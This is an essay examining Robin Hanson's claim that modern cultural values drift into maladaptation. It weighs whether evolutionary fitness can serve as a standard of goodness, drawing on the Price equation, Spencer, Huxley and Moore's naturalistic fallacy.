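# Is Adaptive Fitness a Sound Standard for Judging Cultural Values?

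## The claim that modern values are maladaptive

In evolutionary theory, fitness is the expected success of a gene, person, group or custom in leaving descendants or copies in a given environment. Biologists use the idea to explain why organisms are the way they are. Some writers on culture also use it to criticise how people live, and the most prominent at present is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson holds that the shared values of the modern world have long been drifting in directions that lower the fitness of the people who hold them, and he takes falling birth rates as the main sign. Even if he is right, it is not obvious that this makes those values worse. Whether fitness is a sound standard for judging values is more a philosophical question than a demographic one.

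### How culture evolves

People within a group tend to think and act alike, while groups differ from one another. De Block (2022), in *Culture and Cognitive Science*, starts from this pattern, much of which researchers attribute to culture. Here, a cultural value is a shared standard of what is good or required that people learn mainly from others. Cultural evolution is change in what people believe and do through variation, copying and the unequal success of the variants.

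In a town's restaurants, for example, cooks try new dishes, copy what the full restaurants serve, and drop dishes that nobody orders. The town's cooking can improve this way without anyone understanding why a given dish works. Staff habits are much harder to change, such as whether people cover for each other or whether anyone dares to tell the owner that food has spoiled. A new waiter can't change these habits alone, because everyone else keeps to them. Bad habits of this kind mostly disappear when the restaurant closes and a better-run one replaces it.

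Hanson's argument is about a culture's underlying habits rather than what it produces, and he uses companies as a small-scale model. In a 2024 podcast conversation, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he argues that company cultures change on their own, usually for the worse, even though managers have a lot of money at stake and can fire almost anyone. Industries still improve because good companies replace bad ones. The leaders of civilisations have weaker incentives and less power than a chief executive, and civilisations seldom disappear.

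The theory behind this claim is that people inherit their values more than they choose them. As Hanson summarises it in *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, people adopt values, norms and rules of thumb from cultural ancestors, whom they pick using a few simple biases, and natural selection then acts on the individuals and communities that picked them.

### Hanson's argument

*Our Big Oops* (2025), an essay on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, is the fullest short statement of this claim. It opens with the example of a driver, who can stay on the road only while several things remain within limits: the car's speed, the bends and bumps ahead, and the noise and delay in seeing the road, judging how far to turn the wheel, moving the arms and legs, and getting the tyres to grip. The car leaves the road if enough of these get worse together, even if none of them fails outright.

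For a culture, the corresponding quantities are the variety of cultures and the strength of selection among them, weighed against how fast their surroundings change and how fast norms shift by themselves. Hanson thinks all four were favourable three hundred years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, each reluctant to change. Their surroundings also changed slowly, with population doubling about once in a thousand years. Wars, famines and pandemics were frequent, and when a culture took up norms that weakened it, its neighbours soon replaced it. Shared norms could therefore improve over the centuries without any peasant knowing which norms helped.

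Hanson argues that all four have since got worse. Nations forced the peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, which have largely merged into one global elite culture. Cultures hardly ever die now that people are healthy, rich and mostly at peace, so the main remaining selection pressure is differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have an effect. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years. Meanwhile, modern people most admire activists who changed the culture, for reasons mostly unrelated to whether the change would help a society last. People still copy the successful, but Hanson suspects that the markers they use to recognise success have been going wrong too.

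He infers from this that shared norms should drift into maladaptation. This is a prediction from the four quantities, not a conclusion from inspecting particular norms and finding them harmful. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that he has little confidence either way about any single change in values, but he guesses that the accumulation of a thousand unchecked changes is bad.

The prediction is also limited in scope. Hanson thinks technology and business practice are in fine shape, since a firm can try something new by itself and soon see the result. He worries about norms that a whole society has to share, including what game theorists call equilibria, which are settled patterns from which nobody gains by departing alone. For example, a woman who would like to marry at twenty can do little about it if every man she knows means to wait until thirty. Hanson's slogan, in *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson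 on Deliberate Culture* (2026), is that humanity broke the evolution "of (not in) cultures". His model comes from biology. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's outline of a talk he gave in 2024, starts with the claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, then extends it to cultures, a step on which much of the argument depends.

Hanson uses "drift" more broadly than geneticists, who use it for chance changes in the frequency of genes. His cultural drift covers any change in shared norms that selection does not correct. Some of it is a random walk away from habits that used to work. Some is quite predictable, a slide back towards older human inclinations that selection had moved people away from; his examples are laziness, selfishness, decadence and living for the present. He also thinks that rich societies may be returning to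 the ways of foragers, after several thousand years in which hard conditions had turned foragers into farmers.

Hanson has kept adjusting the account. In *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* (2026), he concedes that lost variety, weaker selection and faster change don't seem enough to explain how quickly things have decayed. He adds that when science, technology and business won prestige by innovating, elites in philosophy, politics and the arts took up innovation too, though a new moral norm's effects on the health of a society may not show for decades or centuries. By contrast, *Cultural Scope* (2026) argues that the damage is probably less severe, because modern culture fixes fewer parts of life than peasant culture did, leaving less for drift to act on.

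### The symptoms and the forecast

Hanson is most confident about fertility. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, he points out that a healthy species does not shrink in times of plenty and peace, and he calls the worldwide fall in births the clearest example of a maladaptive trend. *Our Big Oops* adds, more tentatively, rising mental illness and drug addiction, overcomplicated law, overregulated commerce, and overspending on education and medicine. Unlike a birth rate, which is a count, "overspending" already contains a judgement about how much spending would be right.

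If present trends continue, Hanson expects world population and the world economy to peak fairly soon and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small, insular, fertile religious groups would then take over. His examples are the Amish, who are Protestant farming communities in North America, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. Both populations have been doubling about every twenty years, and he compares them to the Christians who took over the Roman Empire. Once rich and at peace, these groups would build a world culture of their own, with its own activists, and that culture would start to drift too.

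*Four Culture Fixes* says the forecast holds unless human-level AI arrives soon, and it judges human extinction unlikely. Hanson fears losing, at least for a while, things that few earlier cultures had. He names democracy, pacifism, gender equality, sexual freedom, due process in law, open inquiry and modern kinds of art.

### A disputed premise

Other writers dispute most of this, beginning with the cause of low fertility. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the decline to modernity's effect on costs, which has made it cheap to have no children and more expensive to have a third. Chan (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, groups very low fertility with obesity, short sight and chronic anxiety as results of living in conditions that people's evolved tendencies cannot handle. Chan argues that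 crowded, unequal societies full of inflated signs of other people's status make life feel more competitive than it used to, and that some people respond by withdrawing.

Neither account strictly excludes Hanson's. He accepts that old habits are misfiring in new conditions (pensions, for instance, have removed one reason to have children) and adds that healthy cultural evolution would have corrected the misfires faster. How much faster is unknown. *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* uses a factor of about 5.5 and concludes that an error that once lasted fifty years would now last about 275. Hanson did not measure that factor but took a middle answer from five language models.

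*The sterile society* (Tan, 2026) is harder to reconcile with Hanson's view. Tan agrees that variety is disappearing but blames too much selection, whereas Hanson blames too little. Tan argues that competitive pressure leads people and institutions to pursue convenient stand-ins for their real goals, and that whatever does best by those stand-ins crowds out the rest.

Some also doubt the forecast. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a largely sympathetic essay by a writer who had interviewed Hanson, finds the predicted collapse of innovation the weakest part of the case. It quotes Robert Boyd, a founder of the modern study of cultural evolution, who thinks that science and engineering now have their own institutions and depend much less on population size than village invention did. Boyd says that ten billion people is a lot and that he would worry more at a hundred thousand. Hanson replies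 that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

Even if Hanson is right that modern norms are drifting and that the drift lowers fitness, it doesn't follow that the norms are bad.

### Description and verdict

Part of the difficulty is that "maladaptive" has two meanings. In the technical sense, a norm is maladaptive if it lowers the fitness of a stated bearer, in a stated environment, over a stated time. Once these are specified, the claim is factual, and somebody could in principle check it by counting. In ordinary English, the word expresses disapproval. A therapist who calls heavy drinking a maladaptive way of coping means that the patient would be better off without it, regardless of its effect on reproduction. So a reader can go from "this norm lowers the birth rate" to "this norm is a mistake" without noticing that the meaning of "maladaptive" has changed.

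Hanson's own examples show the gap between what is adaptive and what people value. He presents the return to forager ways as a likely form of drift into maladaptation. That return plausibly brings more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, dominance and religion, as well as fewer children. Most readers will welcome some of these changes and regret others. The remedies in *Our Big Oops* are just as mixed. Hanson writes that reviving poverty, war and disease might help to restore selection, but at "obviously severe costs", which are costs by some standard other than fitness.

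Concluding that modern values are bad because they are maladaptive requires a further premise. There are three candidates, which are easy to confuse. The constitutive claim is that being favoured by selection is what makes a value good. The survival argument is that whatever you value, you should want it carried by people or institutions that last. The evidential claim is that a norm's long survival is evidence that it is worth keeping.

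Hanson says he cares about adaptiveness because of the survival argument. In *Neo Social Darwinism* he treats natural selection as a guide to means and leaves people's ultimate ends open. Something like the evidential claim also influences his writing. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says he would like to assume, as most humans throughout history have, that a culture that exists will probably do well by its members.

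The three can give different answers about the same value. Suppose a large, fast-growing church adopts the modern norm against hitting children, and the norm has no effect on the church's growth. The norm satisfies the survival argument, because people who care about it have found a lasting group to carry it on. On the constitutive claim it is not good, because it spreads with a church that selection favours for other reasons. The evidential claim offers it little support either, because the norm is too new to have much of a record.

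Many peoples kept the duty to avenge a murdered kinsman for centuries, and under the evidential claim this counts somewhat in its favour. But in a country with working police and courts, a family's young men go to prison for carrying it out. If selection no longer favours the duty there, on the constitutive claim it is no longer good there, however old it is. The survival argument also gives a person who never cared for revenge no reason to keep the duty going.

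## What fitness measures, and for whom

All three claims require a way to tell which norms are adaptive, and whether a norm is adaptive can depend on the bearer, the environment and the time span.

The Arctic kayak, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson describe in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, shows how much the surroundings matter. Some kayaks weighed under 15 kilograms. A hunter could paddle one at up to seven knots and get close enough to a seal to hit it with a dart. At least eighty generations of people in the far north learned to build them. Then firearms arrived, and hunters could work from the umiak, a slower but steadier boat with more uses. The kayak was as good a boat as ever, but it no longer gave hunters the same advantage.

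The time span matters too. A family that eats its seed grain in a hungry winter has more living children in spring than a neighbour who saved the seed, but quite possibly fewer a year later. Fitness also depends on the bearer, meaning whatever survives and multiplies. A custom of sending younger sons into monasteries lowers those sons' fitness by leaving them childless, but it may raise the family's fitness by keeping the farm in one piece for the eldest and his heirs.

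### Fitness as a propensity

Critics of Darwinism have long complained that "the fittest survive" is a tautology, true just because of what its words mean. If "the fittest" are simply the organisms that survive and breed, the slogan means only that survivors survive. Hanson's claim would be open to the same complaint if a maladaptive culture were simply one that shrinks. Saying that a culture is shrinking because it is maladaptive would then explain nothing.

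In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty answered the complaint by treating fitness as a propensity. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and an organism likewise has some tendency to leave offspring whatever happens to it. They measured this tendency by the expected number of offspring, which is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability. A bird with an even chance of raising no chicks or four has a fitness of 2, although it will never raise exactly two.

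Suppose lightning kills one of two identical twins before he has children, and the other twin later has some. If fitness is the actual number of offspring, the surviving twin was fitter, though the two men were alike in every way that matters. Under the propensity definition, they were equally fit and one was unlucky. "Fitter organisms leave more offspring" then describes a tendency that can fail in a particular case, just as a coin weighted towards heads can land tails.

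This gives the slogan some content, but it still isn't very informative. *Fitness as a function* objects that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why something dissolves, and at best points to an explanation. Sugar dissolves in tea because of how its molecules interact with water, and "soluble" is only a label for the outcome. "Maladaptive" likewise sums up a norm's effect on births, deaths and conversions without explaining how the norm produces it.

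The propensity definition also makes a culture's fitness very hard to measure. A biologist comparing the fitness of dark and pale moths can count thousands of each, so luck mostly averages out. A historian has far fewer cultures to compare, and each may face a given plague or invasion only once, so luck averages out much less. A single world culture is only one case, and its outcome isn't known yet. Hanson therefore has to argue from the conditions under which norms evolve, as he mostly does, because there is no track record to use.

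Averages can mislead over long periods as well. A culture might double in every good generation and shrink to two-fifths of its size in every bad one, with the two equally likely. Its expected growth factor is 1.2 per generation, higher than that of a cautious neighbour whose size never changes. But a good generation and a bad one together multiply its numbers by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. After a typical ten generations, five good and five bad, a population of 100 falls to about 33, while the neighbour's stays at 100. Growth over many generations depends on the product of the growth factors, and a few disasters lower the product much more than they lower the average. The same risky norm, at the same odds, can therefore be more adaptive than a cautious one over thirty years and less adaptive over three hundred.

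### Genes, persons, groups and norms

The fitness of a gene is the expected number of copies it leaves, in any body. The fitness of a person is, in the simplest version, the expected number of children. A gene can therefore spread even if it lowers the fitness of the person who carries it. Suppose a gene inclines a woman to stay unmarried and help bring up her sister's children. She has no children herself, and her niece is half as likely as her daughter would be to carry a rare gene of hers. The gene still leaves more copies if her help lets more than two extra nieces or nephews survive for each child she forgoes.

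A group's success can be measured by how many members it has or by how many new groups split off from it. A nation that triples in population without founding a colony does very well by the first measure but has no offspring by the second. Hanson uses both. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines a talk in which he reasons from species to cultures, which suggests counting the cultures that branch off and those that die out. But his main evidence, the falling birth rate, concerns the number of members.

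Cultural variants, such as a song or a norm about family size, can also spread or die out. In genetics, an individual's fitness depends on how many offspring she has. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) defines a singer's cultural fitness as the number of people in the next generation who learn from her, whether or not they are her relatives. A childless singer with forty pupils has high cultural fitness but a genetic fitness of zero.

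Nettle doubts, however, that cultural fitness is always well defined. Counting descendants requires knowing who influenced whom, and the influence has to run in one direction. If a researcher suggests an idea and then changes her mind after reading a colleague's draft paper about it, neither is the ancestor of the other's view. A populist policy may win people over when they first hear it and lose them once they argue about it, so its fitness is high if one counts the people it attracts and low if one counts the people it keeps. Nettle thinks the idea of inheritance works fairly well for the sounds of a native language, which children learn early and seldom change, but less well for moral judgements, which people revise throughout life in conversation with many others. Most of the values Hanson worries about are of the second kind, so "the fitness of the small-family norm" can only be a rough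 count of how many people hold it.

### How a norm spreads while births fall

Natural selection shaped the minds with which people choose their customs, yet people sometimes take up customs that leave them with fewer descendants. Boyd and Richerson explain this as a drawback of the ability to learn from others, which is very useful overall. A young Aleut can't work out the best kayak by himself, because there are too many choices to make about the frame, the joints, the skins and the season in which to take them, and he can test only one or two changes. He does better to copy the boats he sees, with slight adjustments. Over generations, many people's adjustments produce a boat that none of them could have designed.

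Learning from others requires people to accept a great deal on trust. Selection therefore favours a mind that copies readily, because copying is beneficial on average, even though such a mind also picks up some harmful customs. Boyd and Richerson think nothing could filter out all the harmful customs without also losing the benefits. They compare the problem to the sense of taste. People avoid many poisons because they taste bitter, but some poisons aren't bitter, and some bitter plants are good food once cooked. Family life is especially hard to judge by experience because few people can try several ways of organising a family and compare the results, so most stay close to custom.

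People copy those with prestige even on matters outside their expertise. *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, a post by Hanson, quotes at length from the pair's 2004 book *Not by Genes Alone*. In one study described there, people gave their opinions on student activism after hearing the view of an expert on the subject, an expert on the Ming dynasty, or nobody. The Ming scholar swayed people towards the view they heard as much as the specialist did.

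In a modern economy, people who put off marriage and children to study and build a career have an advantage in competing for high-status jobs. Those jobs give them influence over people other than their own children, such as pupils, employees and readers. This helps spread the attitudes that got them the jobs, including a preference for late marriage and few children. Even if a mother passes on her love of large families to all seven of her children, a head teacher with one child can influence hundreds of pupils. Richerson and Boyd point to the Amish and the Hutterites, another Protestant farming community, as exceptions that support the account. Both groups are fairly wealthy and still have large families, because their customs block this kind of outside influence.

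Hanson accepts this for the present day and adds a variant for earlier centuries. Once parents could use wealth to raise their children's status, parents with fewer children had higher-status children, and people who copied the high-status copied small families too.

A norm that lowers births needs recruits. Boyd and Richerson cite the Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, as one example of a religious group that failed to attract enough. The small-family norm is much less demanding because its holders do have some children, and everyone who admires them is exposed to it.

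### Scoring the small-family norm

These distinctions affect the verdict on, for example, the norm that one or two children are enough, held in a rich country where nearly every child survives and people copy prestigious people. If each generation of holders is 0.7 times the size of the one before and no one else adopts the norm, a hundred holders become seventy after one generation, or about thirty years, and about three after ten generations, or about three hundred years.

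| Bearer | Over 30 years | Over 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| A gene that inclines people to accept the norm | Maladaptive, slightly | Maladaptive, severely |
| A person who follows the norm | Maladaptive: fewer children | Probably maladaptive, unless well-provided children go on to have much larger families |
| A nation that adopts it | Roughly neutral: fewer children to support, and not yet many fewer adults | Maladaptive, unless immigrants make up the numbers |
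| The norm itself | Adaptive: it gains holders faster than it loses them | Depends on recruits |

These estimates rest on the assumptions, and evidence on how the descendants of small families actually fare could change the second row, but the rows would still conflict. Over thirty years, the same norm is adaptive for itself, maladaptive for the people who follow it, and neither for their country.

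The last entry in the table is less gloomy than it may look, because a low-fertility culture could last indefinitely by drawing recruits from a more fertile one. Suppose a religious community of a hundred people has 150 children, and a third of them leave for the low-fertility culture next door. The community stays at a hundred. The low-fertility culture, also a hundred strong, has seventy children of its own and gains fifty recruits, so it grows to 120. If this continues each generation, it levels off at about 167 people, when the fifty recruits offset the missing births. London grew for much of the seventeenth century while burials outnumbered baptisms, because people kept arriving from the countryside. Hanson's forecast that insular religious groups will take over depends on how many of their young people they keep, as well as on how many they have.

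### When selection raises welfare

None of this yet tells us whether selection makes people's lives better. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, gives a precise way of asking. In its simplest form it is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is any quantifiable trait, $w$ is fitness, and a bar means an average. The left-hand side is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. On the right, the covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter, negative if they tend to be less fit, and zero if the trait and fitness have no linear relationship. Dividing by average fitness corrects for overall population growth or decline.

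*The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates the idea with a shopper who finds three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and takes only the best. Average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket because the shopper leaves the two worse apples behind, not because any apple has improved.

Now take two cultures with a hundred people each. Everyone in culture A has a welfare of 2, on some scale of how well a life goes, and everyone in culture B has a welfare of 8. Culture A grows by a factor of 1.5 in a generation and culture B by a factor of 0.7. Children have the welfare typical of the culture they are born into. Average welfare starts at 5, and average fitness is 1.1. The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

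$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \frac{1.5 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 8}{2} - 1.1 \times 5 = 4.3 - 5.5 = -1.2$$

Dividing by 1.1 gives a change of about −1.1, so average welfare falls from 5 to about 3.9. A head count gives the same answer. There are now 150 people with a welfare of 2 and 70 with a welfare of 8, which makes 860 units among 220 people, or about 3.9 each.

Life in each culture is as good as it was, and the average fell only because A now has more people and B has fewer. If the growth factors were swapped, the covariance would be +1.2 and average welfare would rise to about 6.1. If the two cultures grew equally fast, it would stay at 5. Selection raises average welfare only where the covariance is positive, meaning that people with better lives also tend to leave more successors. In the past they often did, to some extent, because starvation and disease reduce both welfare and fitness. But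 that depends on particular conditions, and selection itself does not guarantee it.

If the growth factors stay the same, average welfare is close to 2 after five generations. Total welfare drops from 1,000 to 860 and then to 842, but it has passed 1,200 by the fourth generation because culture A has become so large. Fitness can't settle whether a larger number of worse lives can make up for a lower average. That is a question for population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

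As Nettle points out, the equation is an identity. It rewrites a change that has already happened as a sum of parts, but it can't predict the next change, because the covariance may be different in the next generation. Projecting the two cultures forward five generations requires assuming that their growth factors and welfare levels stay constant, which rarely happens in real cultures.

### Imitation and choice

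The simple form also assumes that descendants have the same value of the trait as their ancestors. With people this is often false, and the full equation has a second term for it:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The new term is the average change between ancestors and their descendants, weighted by how many descendants each ancestor has. In Mann's example, this change is the damage from handling. If the shopper squeezes every apple before choosing and each loses 0.05 in quality, the average quality rises by 0.35, which is 0.4 from selection minus 0.05 from bruising.

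A good objection to Hanson is that people still copy, convert, migrate and change their minds, even though cultures seldom die now. They presumably move towards ways of life that look better to them. Suppose that forty of the 150 people born into culture A join culture B and come to live as well as its other members. Each culture then has 110 people, and average welfare returns to 5. Selection still lowers average welfare by as much as before, but the converts' choices offset the loss. With more than forty converts, average welfare rises above 5.

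Nettle shows with a simulation how strong this effect can be. He modelled a thousand singers over twenty generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation. In one version, singers with complicated, unpredictable songs had more prestige and attracted more pupils, so selection favoured complexity. But the pupils forgot some of the surprising turns and replaced them with more obvious ones, so the songs became steadily simpler despite this selection. In laboratory experiments where each participant learns from the previous one and teaches the next, there is no selection because everyone has exactly one successor, yet orderly features of language and music still emerge.

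Hanson replies that choice does little to improve norms that a whole society has to share, because a lone dissenter bears the burden and gets little of the benefit. This is convincing for some norms, such as the language of the courts, which one person can't change. Boyd and Richerson's point that it is hard to try out a form of family life also gives him some support, since even people who are free to choose may have little evidence to guide them. Family size is a less clear case. A couple can have a fourth child whatever the neighbours think, but they can't by themselves change their friends' scorn or pity, or the long training and small flats that make a fourth child expensive. So a couple can change part of the pattern alone, and whether Hanson is right about fertility depends a lot on how large that part is.

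Even if the reply succeeds, it gives only a reason to think that choice will often fail to correct shared norms. Hanson also needs a reason to think that selection between cultures would correct them in a direction anyone should welcome, and the reply doesn't provide one. If nobody could ever leave culture A or culture B, only selection would be at work, and average welfare would fall to 3.9.

Hanson's concept of drift also covers more than one part of the equation. It includes a slide back towards older human inclinations, which belongs in the second term with the forgetful singers. Nettle argues that this term will often pull culture towards behaviour that used to raise genetic fitness, because genetic selection shaped those inclinations. If so, some of the drift comes from inclinations that were once adaptive but may not suit the present environment, which makes it a problem of environment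 as much as of weak selection.

### Which fitness does Hanson mean?

Richerson and Boyd call the collapse of fertility a spectacular maladaptation, and in *Hail Richerson & Boyd* Hanson presents this as agreement with his own view. But they mean genetic fitness, whereas he means the fitness of civilisations, so the shared word "maladaptive" can make different conclusions look the same. On Richerson and Boyd's account, selection among cultural variants is working vigorously, and it favours small families because others copy the people who have them. Hanson sees the same fall in births as a symptom of selection that has become too weak. Both can be right, since he is talking about selection among whole cultures.

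He also changes the bearer of fitness. It is the species when he observes that a healthy species doesn't shrink in times of plenty, but a culture when he forecasts that the Amish and the Haredim will replace the modern world. The species still does well in that forecast, because the groups that replace the modern world are also human.

Another difficulty follows from Hanson's own claim that the world's cultures are merging. Mann defines a type's selection coefficient, which biologists usually treat as its relative fitness, as its later share of the population divided by its earlier share. In the example above, culture A goes from 50 to about 68 per cent, so its coefficient is about 1.36. A culture that included everyone would have a share of 100 per cent before and after, so its coefficient would be exactly 1 whether its numbers doubled or halved. Since relative fitness requires a competitor,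 Hanson must either compare a world culture with the few groups that have stayed outside it or use "maladaptive" to mean simply that its population will shrink. The second is a reasonable worry, but it is a forecast of population size and involves no comparison between cultures.

He thinks in centuries, which is roughly how long differences in birth rates take to reshape a population. That is a reason to use centuries, but evolutionary theory doesn't determine how many. TheMAIN result depends on the number. On his forecast, the norms of the insular religious groups are highly adaptive over two hundred years, but may lead to another decline over a thousand, since he expects these groups to drift too.

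Hanson's stated concerns suggest a reasonable way to choose the bearer and the period. He wants open inquiry and some other features of modern life to last, so the relevant bearer is whatever can carry those features, and the relevant period is however long he cares about them. Someone who cared mainly about her grandchildren, or about the survival of the human species, could choose differently without making any mistake about evolution. This approach suits the survival argument, which begins with what a person values. Defenders of the constitutive claim can't use it, because if being favoured by selection is what makes a norm good, something other than our values has to determine whose selection counts. Otherwise the small-family norm is both good and bad at once, since it is spreading while the people who follow it are leaving fewer children.

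## Whether "good" can mean "favoured by selection"

The constitutive claim does not specify whose selection counts, but its defenders could stipulate an answer. They might say that a norm is good if selection among whole societies favours it over three hundred years. This would give one verdict on the small-family norm instead of several. The claim itself would still need a defence, and hardly anyone defends it explicitly. Even Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher whom critics most often accuse of holding it, held it only part of the time.

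### Spencer's evolved conduct

Spencer, in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), starts from everyday uses of "good" and "bad". A good knife cuts, a good gun carries far and true, and a bad umbrella fails to keep off the rain. In each case the word describes how well a thing serves an end. Spencer thinks the words do the same for conduct, which has three kinds of end: staying alive, bringing up children, and helping other people to live, or at least not getting in their way.

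He then argues that conduct has been evolving towards serving all three at once. Among animals that prey on one another, one creature's success is another's failure. A hawk, for example, can feed its brood only by killing small birds. Conduct can develop further where people pursue their ends without blocking each other's, and further still where they help each other. Spencer therefore places the highest conduct in permanently peaceful societies. He concludes that "good" is the name people give to more evolved conduct.

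Spencer coined "survival of the fittest", but his standard is gentler than that phrase suggests. He counts the length and fullness of lives, and asks only that parents rear the "needful number" of young. A couple who bring up two children with great care might do well by his standard even if they have low fitness in the modern sense, which counts descendants. He also assumes that evolution has a direction, which biologists no longer accept. Anyone reviving his view has to replace "more evolved" with "favoured by selection", and by that standard the hawk's way of life counts as good just as easily as the peaceful society's.

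Spencer then qualifies his conclusion, because calling life-preserving conduct good assumes that life is worth living. Pessimists and optimists disagree about that, but according to Spencer both judge life by whether it brings more pleasure than pain. He concludes that conduct is good or bad according to its total effects on pleasure and pain, so evolved conduct is good only if it promotes happiness.

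G. E. Moore criticised the inconsistency in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). If pleasure is the standard, the degree of evolution is at best a sign of goodness, and a reliable one only if more evolved conduct is always pleasanter on the whole. Moore also noticed that Spencer seems to value extra life for its own sake, provided that it is worth living. A hundred people with nine units of pleasure each have 900 units in total, while a thousand people with half a unit each have 500. Spencer would seem to favour the thousand, because they have more life and a positive balance of pleasure, but someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good has to prefer the hundred.

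### Huxley's reply

T. H. Huxley, a biologist and Darwin's best-known public defender, attacked the "ethics of evolution" in his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too. The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist, so knowing where a feeling came from gives us no new reason to prefer it to another.

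A defender could answer that the constitutive claim covers only what selection still favours, not everything with an evolutionary history. But the claim would still imply that theft can be as good as honesty. In a town where nearly everyone is honest, people leave their doors unlocked and a thief does very well. As thieves multiply, people buy locks and each thief does worse, until theft pays no better than honest work. If fitness follows income, selection then favours neither way of life, and both can persist.

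Huxley also complained that "fittest" sounds like "best", although which organisms are fittest depends entirely on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms (microscopic algae) and the tiny organisms that turn snow red. In the introductory essay he added to *Evolution and Ethics* in 1894, he wrote more exactly that the survivors are the best adapted to the conditions of the period, and fittest only in that respect.

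Huxley then went further and claimed that virtue is in all respects opposed to what brings success in the struggle for existence, so that ethical progress means fighting selection. That claim is too strong. Huxley himself had remarked that wolves can hunt in packs only because they don't attack one another during the chase. Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, lists care for relatives, food sharing, trading of favours and peaceful settlement of disputes among the behaviours that evolutionary theory can explain. If virtue always reduced fitness, fitness would still be a perfect guide to goodness, because we could identify good conduct by its lower fitness. But helping others sometimes increases fitness and sometimes doesn't, so Huxley's examples support only the more modest conclusion that being fit and being good need not coincide.

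### Three objections with one name

Critics often dismiss the constitutive claim as a "naturalistic fallacy". Curry found at least eight supposed mistakes that go by that name. Three of them are relevant to the fitness standard, and each challenges a different claim.

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Applied to fitness, his objection runs:

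1. "This norm lowers the fitness of the nation that holds it" states only what is the case.
2. "The nation ought to drop this norm" states what people ought to do.
3. Nothing about what people ought to do follows from statements of what is the case alone.
4. So the argument from lower fitness to dropping the norm needs a further premise, which states an end or a value.

Curry illustrates the point with a New York commuter. The fact that the Number 4 train goes to Grand Central gives the commuter no reason to take it unless he wants to go there. Curry also recalls the philosopher Peter Singer's reply to the biologist E. O. Wilson, who had argued that we ought not to imperil the common gene pool because our genes came from it and will return to it. Singer objected that this argument needs the premise that we ought not to endanger the long-term survival of our genes, which Wilson had neither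 stated nor defended.

Hume's objection applies to the inference from a fact about fitness to a verdict, but not to the constitutive claim, which could itself serve as the missing premise. The verdict follows if the defender adds that "norms that lower fitness are bad, and people ought to drop bad norms." Hume shows that the defender has to state this premise openly and support it.

Moore did attack the premise, at least when someone offers it as a definition. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he gave the name "naturalistic fallacy" to identifying goodness with some other property that good things have. Philosophers call his main argument the open-question argument:

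1. If "good" meant "favoured by selection", then asking whether a norm that selection favours is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.
2. Someone who understands both expressions can sensibly wonder whether a norm that selection favours is good.
3. So "good" does not mean "favoured by selection".

Moore allowed that all good things might share some other property, just as all yellow things reflect light of a certain kind. His argument is therefore compatible with the claim that whatever selection favours is in fact good, and only rules out establishing that claim by definition.

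A related argument of Moore's is more damaging to anyone who wants to criticise modern culture. If one person defines "good" as "pleasant" and another defines it as "desired", they cannot really argue, because each has only decided how to use a word. Likewise, if "bad" means "maladaptive", a critic who calls modern norms both maladaptive and bad makes the same complaint twice. A couple with one child can agree that their choice is "bad" in this sense and still have no reason to regret it.

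The appeal to nature is cruder than either argument:

1. Natural selection is a natural process, so what it favours is natural.
2. Whatever is natural is good.
3. So whatever selection favours is good.

The objection is to the second premise. If "natural" means not made by humans, then smallpox is natural and the vaccine isn't. If it means belonging to the natural world, then, as Curry notes, every possible state of affairs is equally natural, so we can't use naturalness to identify the good ones. This objection defeats people who argue that what selection favours is good because it is natural, but a defender of the constitutive claim needn't argue that, and Hanson doesn't. Some of the cultural drift he deplores is a return to older human inclinations, so on his account what comes naturally is often the problem.

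### Does Moore's test prove too much?

Moore's test would also rule out "good means pleasant", "good means desired" and probably every other definition of "good" anyone has proposed. This is an obvious objection to the test, but Moore intended the result, and he thought that most earlier moral philosophy had made the same mistake. He also insisted that a person can call pleasure good without saying that "pleasure" and "good" mean the same, just as an orange can be yellow although "orange" and "yellow" are different ideas. A hedonist can therefore give up the definition and still defend the substantive claim that pleasure is good, and a believer in fitness can do the same for fitness.

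The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out the main other replies that try to save the definition. Some critics say that Moore begs the question by assuming what his opponent denies, that the question is open. Others point out that people use many concepts competently without being able to spell them out, so a correct analysis can be surprising, and a question might feel open only because nobody has thought hard enough. The usual answer is that people who accept a correct analysis come in time to see it as merely spelling out what they meant. That hasn't happened with "good" and "pleasant", even among convinced hedonists. It seems even less likely with "favoured by selection", an idea that most people who have called something good had never come across. Shackel (2021) argues that a reconstructed version of Moore's argument withstands some of the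 standard objections better than the usual version.

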